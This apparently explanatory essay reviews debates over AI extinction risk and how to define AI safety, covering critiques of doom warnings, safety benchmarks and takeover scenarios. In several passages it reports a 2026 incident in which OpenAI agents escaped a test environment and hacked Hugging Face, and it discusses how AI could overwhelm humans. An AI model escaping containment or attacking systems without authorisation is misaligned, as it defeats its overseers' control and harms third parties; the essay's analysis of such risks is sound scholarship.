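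Bender and colleagues have not changed their view, and they recommend Eryk Salvaggio's article *Models Don't Go Rogue*, which rejects the idea that OpenAI's models "escaped containment". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, felt that the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", though nobody can check that judgement. The incidents are good evidence for one premise of the catastrophe argument, that developers cannot reliably control what their systems pursue. They are much weaker evidence for the other premises, and Futrelle himself says the agents showed no superhuman intelligence. Loss of control over a group of AI agents is no longer speculative, though it is still fair to describe extinction that way.

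Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, responds to a related argument, that people have predicted doom before. He grants that the fears about the millennium bug and about black holes from the Large Hadron Collider came to nothing. But he points out that there was a real wolf in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, so earlier false alarms don't show that a new warning is false.

### What an idea's origin can show

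The history in the TESCREAL paper cannot rule out the danger that machines will escape human control, because whether they can does not depend on what the people who first worried about it thought of IQ. Researchers now use correlation to detect discrimination, even though Francis Galton, who worked out the statistical idea, also founded eugenics.

The history also fits some people much better than others. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the label helps outsiders see assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay leads to deaths, but both assume that AI will do much to decide the future and that minds descended from ours should spread to the stars. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry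 about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual, because whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might drive humanity extinct in 30 years. Torres has supported a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants.

Many people who give such warnings belong to none of the seven movements. Phillips mentions Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about AI's danger to the banking system. That danger is far less severe than extinction, but his warning doesn't come from a belief in posthuman minds. The case for priority doesn't need longtermism either, since it can rest on concern for people now alive. Bender and Hanna call doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin" because, they say, both believe that AI's development is inevitable.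 This is wrong about MIRI, whose leaders ask for a worldwide ban and so presumably think that development can be stopped.

The history still helps in judging how much weight to give agreement among safety researchers. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society told Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that effective-altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. If donors who share a set of assumptions pay for many of a field's posts, people who hold those assumptions are more likely to apply and to stay. Their agreement is then weaker evidence to an outsider than the same agreement among people who came to the question separately.

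Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on history. They hold that nobody can properly test a system meant for every task, because nobody can list what it should and should not do. A program that only looks for tumours in scans has a definite job, and a hospital can measure how often it fails. Jenna Burrell, who edited the journal issue with Metcalf, told Hendrix that people have a much better chance of understanding and controlling a tool with one purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They say that no test of a weak system can show how a superintelligence will behave. Developers can usefully test a general system for particular dangers, such as willingness to help someone make a pathogen, but they can't test all the uses that millions of customers will find. The replies to the rest of the paper don't refute this argument,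 and people who fear extinction have as much reason to accept it as anyone.

### Who gains from talk of extinction

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that draws on the hype about a technology and adds to it. Warnings that a machine could kill everyone can attract investors because they imply that the machine is very powerful. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", made a similar point about the pause letter, saying that its narrative "benefits the supporters" of the institute behind it. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) accuses "corporate-leaning institutes" that study AI hazards of helping the industry spread its speculations.

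Gebru, who won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026, made the accusation more specific that autumn. In an interview with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she connected the warnings with the share offerings that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning and the defence contracts they wanted. She hears in the warnings a coded message that AI will bring utopia if "we, the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. On Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that the companies were lobbying to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. She called this "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets control of the rules that should restrain it. Goodman (2026) reported in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that two days before that interview, Musk, Amodei and other executives had signed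 a set of voluntary safety standards with President Trump at the White House, which fits her argument.

This explains the motives of some people who give warnings, but not others. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and then warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, adding, "This is not a marketing stunt." Phillips points to independent academics and regulators who say that the dangers are serious. Companies also don't usually market a product by encouraging Congress to ban it, and Phillips describes how Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were preparing a bill to permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI.

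Gebru's version is also hard to test. She told Duran that the companies had stepped up the rhetoric ahead of their share offerings, and that they were now using it as an excuse not to hold them. If her theory fits both, neither is much evidence for it. Anthropic went public two weeks later, on 19 November, and Alberto Toscano's In These Times article *The Superintelligence Racket* promptly accused the industry of holding the public to ransom. Financial interest can also be a reason to play down the risk of extinction. A Google vice president wrote a well-known essay against making extinction a priority with three other people, and strict rules on advanced AI would restrict his company. His job doesn't refute his argument, and the same goes for an Anthropic employee who thinks that AI may kill us.

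A better version of the claim does not depend on motives. Seymour accepts that Coxon and his former colleague Evan Hubinger mean what they say, but he thinks their sincerity still helps the companies, because conscientious people can tell themselves that they must build the technology before someone worse does. Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, goes further and sets accuracy aside. He argues that hype is a problem because it concentrates power and resources in the AI industry and denies the public a say in where AI is going, and he wants people to respond by undermining the legitimacy of those who spread it. True statements can also have those effects, so Green's argument leaves open whether the warnings are correct. If they are, discrediting the people who give them could do a great deal of damage.

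That still leaves a reason to look at what people ask for when they give a warning. When a chief executive predicts disaster and asks for voluntary standards, the public has good reason to be suspicious. It has little reason to be suspicious when the person giving the warning wants the government to shut the project down.

### Who answers for the damage

Gebru and colleagues write that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." If a newspaper reports that AI agents escaped and hacked a company, nobody in the story is to blame. The newspaper can report just as accurately that OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents in a test environment that failed to hold them, and that the agents broke into another company's systems. Readers then know whom a court could order to pay. Gebru and colleagues add that exaggerated talk of machine minds leads people to trust what a chatbot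 tells them.

Someone can accept all of this and still fear catastrophe. A dog's owner may be held responsible when it bites a child, even though the dog did the biting and the owner had told it not to. Coxon blamed the companies, not their machines, when he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". The replies weaken this claim the least of the four, mainly because few people who fear catastrophe have any reason to deny it.

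Lawsuits are not a complete remedy, because courts award damages after the harm, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Gebru and colleagues partly allow for this, since they want companies to document and disclose their training data and the design of their models whether or not anything has gone wrong. But disclosure alone does not stop a company from building something dangerous.

### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

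Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make a more conciliatory argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, starting from extinction and working back to the present. They responded to the one-sentence statement of May 2023 by asking how one species has wiped out another, and found that it happens through competition for resources, hunting, or changes to the environment. To compete with people, AI would need an economy that ran without them, from mines to chip factories. To hunt them, it would need control of weapons of mass destruction. To ruin the climate, it would need far more power plants and data centres, which people build. At each of these points, people would see the danger coming and could step in.

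A clever enough machine might get past the checkpoints by persuading people to do the work for it. Richards and colleagues reply that the defence is the same as for today's scams and disinformation, which is to teach people to recognise manipulation and to build tools that detect it. Work on present harms would then also close off the routes to extinction. They object to making existential risk a global priority, partly because they think it would distract people from known harms, but they don't want research on it to stop.

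The argument is convincing about weapons. An autonomous weapon that can kill on a large scale is dangerous however intelligent the machine controlling it is, so both camps have reason to oppose it. The argument is less convincing about manipulation, because training that protects people from a human scammer may not protect them from a much better manipulator. Some routes to disaster also need not pass through an earlier stage that people can see. In Critch and Krueger's example, a system overwhelms people simply by copying itself quickly, without starting from a fully automated economy.

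Richards and colleagues also expect a superintelligence to look after humanity, because it would depend on us much as we depend on plants for oxygen. But it could look after people and still deny them control over their future, just as farmers take good care of wheat but decide for themselves what happens to the field. Christiano fears roughly this outcome, a takeover that everybody survives.

They compare the case for giving extinction risk priority with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is. They ask whether researchers who really found extinction plausible would want to stop all AI research now, and suspect that most would say no. But MIRI's leaders do want a ban on the most advanced work, and the comparison with Pascal fails for anyone who puts the risk at 10%, because that is not a remote chance.

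Someone also has to act on the checkpoints. Richards and colleagues describe full automation as a long process, with time to intervene at every major step. But companies automate because it is profitable, and no single factory will look like the one that goes too far. Whoever intervenes will need the legal power to overrule the company that owns the factory, and a reason to use that power while the factory is still making money.

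## The case for one field that covers every harm from AI

People can disagree about which harm from AI matters most and still belong to the same field, just as doctors disagree about which disease should get the most money. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that AI safety should be this kind of field. They say the definition matters because a field's boundaries affect what its researchers read, who judges their work and which experts a government asks for advice.

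### Three definitions

Under the *Safety Conception*, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. The size of the harm, its date and the researcher's methods make no difference. Under the *Catastrophic Conception*, AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. Under the *Engineering Conception*, it is a branch of safety engineering, the discipline whose members look for hazards in aircraft or chemical plants, estimate how likely each one is and try to reduce the risk. A project then counts only if it uses methods of that kind. If the Catastrophic Conception is taken in its strict form, some typical projects fall like this:

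| Project | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen | in | in | in |
| Auditing a face program for errors on darker faces | in | out | in |
| Arguing that machines with almost any goal would seek power | in | in | out |
| Interviewing workers who filter violent text, in order to prevent trauma | in | out | out |
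| Working out what a company owes someone its program has wronged | out | out | out |

Many AI safety researchers would probably accept the Safety Conception if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the field often works by a different one. They distinguish a *manifest* concept, the rule people believe they follow when they use a word, from an *operative* concept, the rule they actually follow. A club, for example, may describe itself as open to all but admit only friends of its members. Wikipedia's editors define AI safety as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, but add that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks. In a 2022 guide to the field, the researcher Sam Bowman used "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably.

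These examples show writers switching from the broad definition to the narrow one without saying so. However, Harding and Kirk-Giannini chose the examples and did not count how common such usage is, and emphasizing one kind of harm need not exclude the others. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* points out that lawmakers are no more consistent. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination as a safety matter, while California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, dealt with mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million.

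### What a definition is for

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use a method that philosophers call *conceptual engineering*, which asks which concept of AI safety it would be best to have. They take this approach because showing that people use a word inconsistently doesn't settle how they should use it. They judge each definition by how well it explains what makes the field's typical research a single field and how well it helps to reduce harm from AI.

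They think the Catastrophic Conception explains the field's unity poorly, because most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on existing models, and the results apply to harms of any size. A language model writes hate speech for the same reason that it writes instructions for making a bomb, which is that it learned from text of both kinds. The Engineering Conception leaves out the argument that machines with very different goals would all seek power, because that argument is philosophy, yet almost everyone counts it as AI safety. A definition broader than the Safety Conception would do no better, because it would include projects unrelated to harm and leave nothing to unite the field.

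Someone who prefers the Catastrophic Conception can reply that experiments on today's models belong to the field when they prepare for future ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate this reply and object that two researchers could then run the same experiment, but only the one who wrote a paragraph about future systems would have done AI safety. In practice, they argue, that favours people who already accept the Catastrophic Conception. Their complaint about gatekeeping is fair, but their own definition has the same feature, since it also depends on a project's aim. If two engineers make the same image classifier more reliable, one to protect hospital patients and the other to sell more cameras, only the first would be doing AI safety under their definition.

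### Whether one field would reduce more harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities to see which definition would reduce harm most. The first ranks projects by how much harm of any kind they are likely to prevent, and consults experts on the same basis. The other two work the same way, except that one considers only catastrophic harm from future systems and the other considers only engineering methods. They conclude that the first community would prevent the most harm. They add that under the Catastrophic Conception, a company could talk about safety while resisting effective rules. This would be a form of *safety-washing*, presenting work or products as safety progress when they do little to reduce harm.

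The main conclusion is true almost by definition, because the best ten projects from a list of 100 will be at least as good as the best ten from only 50 of them. But a definition of AI safety only determines which projects are on the list. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also assume that people in the unrestricted community pick well from it, and nothing in the Safety Conception ensures that they do.

Reviewers in a combined field might even pick worse, because a field can gain from being narrow. Reviewers who have spent years on one problem can spot a weak paper about it. If a panel has to compare a method for reading a model's internal calculations with a study of content moderators' working conditions, few of its members will be able to judge both. Cancer patients aren't harmed when cardiologists study only the heart, because others in the health service decide how to divide the money.

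The argument for a single field is stronger against isolating research on existential risk than against specialising in it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want this research to appear at the same conferences as research on other harms, and they oppose a separate discipline for existential risk under any name. But Critch describes existential safety as a speciality within a broad field of AI safety, which fits their definition.

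Some people will worry that catastrophic risk would get less attention in a field that covers every harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would lose only its automatic priority. If work on catastrophe prevents more harm than other work, people who rank by merit will still put it first. If it doesn't, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect, putting it first would be a mistake.

This is sound in principle, but it requires people to be able to rank the work, and nobody can measure the benefit of work on catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves observe that technical work is much easier to do and to assess on systems that exist. Reviewers who prefer results they can assess will therefore tend to pass over work on future systems, even where its expected benefit is larger. Longtermist reviewers, on the other hand, might put almost any work on extinction ahead of almost any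 work on bias. A funder who wanted both would probably have to reserve money for each, which is fairly close to having two fields.

A broad label has political effects too. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* warned in 2024 that conservatives would dismiss all of AI safety as "woke AI" if the term included decisions about which ethnicities an image generator should show. Tech Policy Press' *From doomsday to due diligence a broader mandate for AI safety* predicts instead that a broad definition would widen support. Lawmakers could act on failures they can observe without having to decide whether superintelligence is coming, and experts in ethics or software security would join a coalition that recognised their work. Both predictions could come true, because a label that attracts ethicists may put off conservative lawmakers.

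### What harm reduction leaves out

Even the Safety Conception does not cover all of AI ethics. Suppose a benefits office, without consulting anyone, replaces its staff with a program that makes fewer mistakes. Fewer people suffer from wrong decisions, but claimants may still object that the office had no authority to do this and that nobody will explain refusals to them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that questions about power and legitimacy are not naturally questions about reducing harm. They also accept that transparency may be valuable for its own sake, and that accountability is mainly about justice for people AI has harmed.

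But elsewhere they list "private concentration of power and resources" among the topics that clearly belong to AI safety. The two statements are consistent if one researcher can study concentrated power as a cause of harm while another asks whether anyone should have so much power, however kindly they use it. Gebru and colleagues raised the second concern when they demanded a say for the people AI affects. A government that funded a single field of AI safety and assumed this covered AI ethics too would miss much of what these critics care about.

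### A review of 383 papers

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) start from published research instead of definitions. They see three possible problems with tying AI safety to existential risk. Doing so may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public into thinking that the field studies only existential risk, and lead people who don't believe predictions of extinction to resist safety measures in general.

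On 1 November 2023 they searched two academic databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers on AI or machine learning whose titles, abstracts or keywords contained a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They narrowed the results with terms for the stages of a system's life, such as "design", "train" and "delete". This gave them 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by working outwards from 11 influential ones. They kept 383 after dropping papers that were not mainly about AI, that did not give a need for safe AI as a motive, or that applied only to one narrow use.

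Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers by the risks they addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training images that cause a classifier to make mistakes. The next three groups, in descending order, dealt with a lack of monitoring (including research on how opaque systems reach their answers), badly specified systems, and weak control over what a system pursues. Smaller groups dealt with unsafe exploration, deliberate attacks and conditions that change over time. The smallest group, which includes the papers on existential risk, dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as a machine tampering with its own reward. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that the breadth of this research challenges the association of AI safety mainly with existential risk.

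Their search terms made that result very likely. Robustness largely means coping with noise, outliers and unfamiliar conditions, so a search for "robust" will find many papers on those subjects. A statistician who makes a classifier less sensitive to bad labels may never have used the phrase "AI safety". Dropping papers without a safety motive removes some of these, but the reviewers must judge what counts as a safety motive. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they also left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where many people who worry about extinction publish.

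The review is therefore good evidence that a lot of research fits the Safety Conception, at least up to 2023, but it reveals little about what people mean by "AI safety". Finding that out would require looking at who uses the phrase, for example in job advertisements and calls for grant applications, and at what work they accept under it. The three drawbacks are plausible, but the review doesn't measure them either. Testing them would take a poll of the public and a survey of researchers who stayed away.

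### How smaller harms could add up

The two kinds of research would be more closely connected if today's harms could lead to a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how they might. Most writers have imagined a *decisive* risk, in which an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, destroys humanity or permanently cripples it. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

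Her illustration, set in 2040, describes a catastrophe that no AI system in the story could have caused alone. Convincing fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals get into networks through household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

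One objection is that humanity has survived and rebuilt after earlier civilisations collapsed. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing Covid-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but the world recovered from it. It is therefore no evidence that a collapse would be permanent, which an existential catastrophe has to be.

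In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that every reaction in such scenarios makes things worse. Kasirzadeh, for instance, expects citizens to resist surveillance but thinks governments may respond by watching them more closely. Jedlička argues that real societies notice what is happening to them and sometimes change course.

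In an invented example, a society's survival depends on whether repair increases with the damage. The society starts with 100 points of resilience, AI removes 6 points a year, and a shock will eventually come that only a society with at least 60 points can survive. If institutions repair 4 points a year regardless of the damage, resilience falls by 2 points a year and drops below 60 after 20 years. If people instead repair a fifth of the accumulated damage each year, the damage never exceeds 30 points, because at that level the yearly repairs equal the yearly harm. Resilience then stays at 70 or above, and the society survives the shock whenever it comes.

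Nobody knows which of these a real society would resemble. Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations, central control of the most advanced systems, and a network of bodies that would watch for warning signs in different sectors, as financial regulators do. Jedlička's objection is that the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause severe social conflict before the technology arrives, much as a false rumour that a bank is failing can start the run that ruins it.

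Harms can also build up without ending in collapse. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies this idea to everyday conversations with AI systems. The effects of these conversations may grow through repetition, and they are harder to notice or trace to a cause than a single disaster.

If accumulative risk is real, people who care only about catastrophe have a reason to support some research on present harms. That is a weaker conclusion than Harding and Kirk-Giannini's. Kasirzadeh notes that not every social risk has existential implications, and a program that misjudges the gender of a face might have none. Someone could also accept her whole argument and keep the Catastrophic Conception by adding manipulation and surveillance to the list of possible causes of catastrophe.

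### The people around the system

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House's science office, argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that researchers can miss a harm of any size if they test only the AI system. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on AI models. Lazar and Nelson called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and said that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI, current or potential.

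Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, turned this idea into a procedure. The 13 researchers, all at Google DeepMind, drew on a change in safety engineering, where engineers used to examine each part of a system for possible failures and then add up the results. This method works badly where people and software interact freely, because the danger may lie in the interaction. Weidinger and colleagues therefore want evaluations at three layers. For misinformation, evaluators at the *capability* layer measure how often a system produces false statements. At the *human interaction* layer, they study whether users believe those statements, which may depend on how the product labels them. At the *systemic impact* layer, they look for effects on public trust, which may depend on whether a country has good fact-checkers.

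Weidinger and colleagues collected the existing evaluations of generative AI in October 2023. Most covered only capability, and three-quarters dealt with text. Four dealt with audio and none with video. Even among the 83 evaluations of how systems portray social groups, few covered age, religion or disability.

The same three layers apply to catastrophic risks. An evaluator could test whether a model gives correct instructions for making a pathogen, whether a novice can follow them in a laboratory, and whether companies that sell DNA check their orders. But Weidinger and colleagues concede that systemic effects often become clear only after release, although forecasts and experience with similar technologies can give some warning. Late discovery lets misinformation do harm in the meantime, and it is useless if nobody can undo the failure.

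Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite this work as suggesting the Engineering Conception. The work fits that conception loosely at best, because Weidinger and colleagues also want psychology experiments and labour market studies, which few engineers would consider engineering methods.

Safety research has also produced a mathematical argument for consulting more people. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, report it from a talk by Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT. He and Simon Zhuang had proved that, under mild assumptions, a machine that maximises only some of the things a person cares about eventually produces arbitrarily bad results for that person, because it takes resources from everything its objective leaves out. Hadfield-Menell then replaced the one person who has several concerns with several people who have one concern each. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol each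 have 30 units of some resource, and a program's objective counts only Ann and Ben. The program will move Carol's 30 units to them, leaving her worse off than if nobody had built it.

The proof assumes that the concerns are independent. If Ann and Ben also benefit from what Carol has, the program can help them by leaving her something. Audience members questioned how well the result applies to real systems.

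At the same workshop, Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented an experiment in consulting the public. A representative sample of 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a language model. Researchers then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The two models differed little. They performed equally well, and the one trained on the public's principles showed slightly less bias on a standard test.

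### Accidents and attacks

A field that covers every harm has to include deliberate ones, which engineers often treat as a matter of security. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as withstanding intentional attacks. In their example, noise may garble a message by accident, so the sender adds a checksum, a number calculated from the text. If the receiver calculates a different number, he knows that something went wrong. But an attacker who changes the text can calculate a new checksum to match, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key shared only with the receiver.

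A system can be safe without being secure, or the reverse. A self-driving car may drive well and still be easy to hack, and a medical system may protect its data and still give biased advice. But either kind of weakness can lead to the other. A hacker can crash the car, and a propagandist can exploit a model's predictable bias.

The International AI Safety Report includes malicious use under safety, as would the Safety Conception. Lin and colleagues prefer to keep the terms "safety" and "security" separate, so that funders and lawmakers match the remedy to the threat. Britain has renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

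The distinction between safety and security is hardest to apply when the attacker is itself an AI system. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the incident was a security problem for Hugging Face, because an attacker was trying to get in, and a safety problem for OpenAI, because nobody there had authorised the attack. Stronger security at Hugging Face might have kept the agents out, but it would not have changed what they were trying to do.

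## Whether AI safety meets the tests of a research field

A definition of AI safety can settle which work belongs to it, but not whether the work is good. Outsiders can judge that by looking at how the researchers operate. In a healthy field, researchers share questions, agree on methods for answering them and train newcomers in them. People outside their circle check their work, later results build on earlier ones, and somebody corrects the mistakes. Respected fields sometimes fail these tests. In the 2010s, for example, psychologists found that many of their best-known results didn't hold up when others repeated the experiments.

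The six tests matter to someone who can't check the research herself and has to decide how far to trust it. Researchers could be right or wrong about whether machines will escape human control regardless of how they do on the tests.

### Shared questions

Parts of AI safety have shared questions. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain what an AI model does by studying the calculations inside it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) drew up a long list of open questions, including how to watch a running model for unsafe reasoning. They worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several non-profits and universities such as Harvard and MIT. It is a good sign that people from rival organisations could agree on which questions were open.

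Researchers across AI safety as a whole agree less, and their disagreement goes beyond the dispute over scope that Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe. Some think safety requires a deep theory of intelligence. Others expect many partial measures to reduce the risk substantially. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a team at Google DeepMind, one commenter complained that much of the field no longer even aspired to solve misalignment, and another replied that nearly all progress comes from partial improvements. This disagreement affects what counts as a result. A monitor that catches 90% of an AI agent's harmful actions is a success to the second commenter, but the first might say it does not address the real problem.

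Researchers in a field can also share too many assumptions. Eric Drexler, a veteran writer on advanced AI, says that studies of AI safety have adopted an anthropomorphism that "approaches dogma". He means that researchers assume, without examining the idea, that any sufficiently capable problem-solver will resemble an animal, even though AI systems did not evolve by struggling to survive. This criticism is a little unfair to people who make the instrumental convergence argument, since they give a reason for their view, but Drexler thinks they take for granted that the machine has lasting goals.

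### What safety benchmarks measure

The closest thing AI safety has to an agreed method is the *benchmark*, a standard set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A safety benchmark is useful if a higher score means a safer model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether a higher score often just means a more capable model. If so, a company could train a bigger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety.

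They first measured general capability. They took 26 chat models and 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled the scores so that every test had an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used a standard statistical method, principal component analysis, to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. If *B*ᵢⱼ is the rescaled score of model *i* on test *j*, and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that test, the model's capability score is

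*c*ᵢ = Σⱼ *B*ᵢⱼ *w*ⱼ.

This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' scores. Among the models Ren and colleagues list, it ranged from −7.56 for the smallest version of Qwen-1.5 to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, a large model.

Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the exact reverse. They counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

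| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in experiments on overseeing AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Doesn't repeat common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
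| GCG attacks | Resists computer-generated text designed to defeat its safeguards | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. On some others, more capable models scored worse. They were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone make a weapon, so a company cannot assume that a more capable model will be safer.

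A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capabilities. A model that repeats fewer myths is safer in one respect, even if the only reason is that it knows more. Ren and colleagues argue that if larger models will fix a problem anyway, safety researchers should spend their effort on something else. They also say that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good.

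Sometimes a safety measure can be fixed simply by removing the part that depends on accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure of this, the Brier score, adds the calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. When Ren and colleagues used a measure without the second term, the correlation fell to 20.1%.

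The paper also calls alignment theory, the practice of reasoning from imagined future disasters to research problems today, "a counterproductive paradigm". Its results show that plausible arguments are a poor guide to what a benchmark measures, but they give much weaker support for this broader conclusion. A theorist who argues that a superintelligent machine would resist being switched off is making a claim that a 2024 ranking of 26 chat models doesn't test.

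In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of which concerned safety. They reasoned that if two benchmarks both measure bias, models that rank high on one should rank high on the other. For safety benchmarks, the agreement was often weak, so a buyer can infer little from a model's good score on one bias test about how it would score on another. Some of the benchmarks may be faulty, or a word like "bias" may cover several separate things, since a model could treat women fairly and old people unfairly.

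Combined safety scores are hard to interpret. According to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), HELM Safety averages five benchmarks into a single score that people commonly read as a measure of how safe a model is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed about 210 benchmarks and found that only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. It also found that 68% tested only single exchanges and so would miss harm that takes several steps, which is more worrying now that AI systems work as agents.

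Many of these faults are common throughout AI research. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for reasoning and for knowledge, two supposedly different abilities, often ranked models similarly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which only 16% of AI benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a model that scores 81 is better than one that scores 79 or whether the difference is due to chance. But safety researchers have less excuse for relying on such scores, because companies and governments may use them to decide whether to release a model.

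Researchers also disagree about methods other than benchmarks. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Most thought that studies of real people were valuable, but they disagreed about which kinds gave valid evidence, and technical researchers tended to value such studies less. One interviewee complained of an "obsession with a single metric". The study recruited mainly through one conference on safe and ethical AI, whose participants were probably more interested than most researchers in working across disciplines.

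### Training, and a community that recruits

AI safety does well on the test of training new researchers. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, received about 20 times as many applications in late 2025 as three years earlier. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* compares MATS's admission rate to Harvard's.

Counts of researchers are rougher. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people are working out the internal mechanisms of AI models. The Shallow Review (2025) gives 30 to 60 for a more practical kind of interpretability. The two groups overlap, so the figures can't be added together. The podcaster Robert Wiblin says mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Any total for AI safety as a whole would depend mostly on how AI safety is defined.

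Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, studied how people enter AI safety and what holds the community together. Their 2024 article in First Monday describes a student who joins a university group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and debates it on web forums. She takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the same forums in her spare time. Eventually she realises that one community has shaped most of her big decisions.

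The student is invented, but Ahmed and colleagues thought the path was typical. They did a qualitative study of four places where the community forms its ideas. The first combines web forums with career advice, and the others are AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Each can reinforce the rest. Someone who reads a forecast of imminent danger may ask for career advice, take up a research problem that the forums consider urgent, and win a prize from judges who read the same forecast. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one *epistemic community*, a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge.

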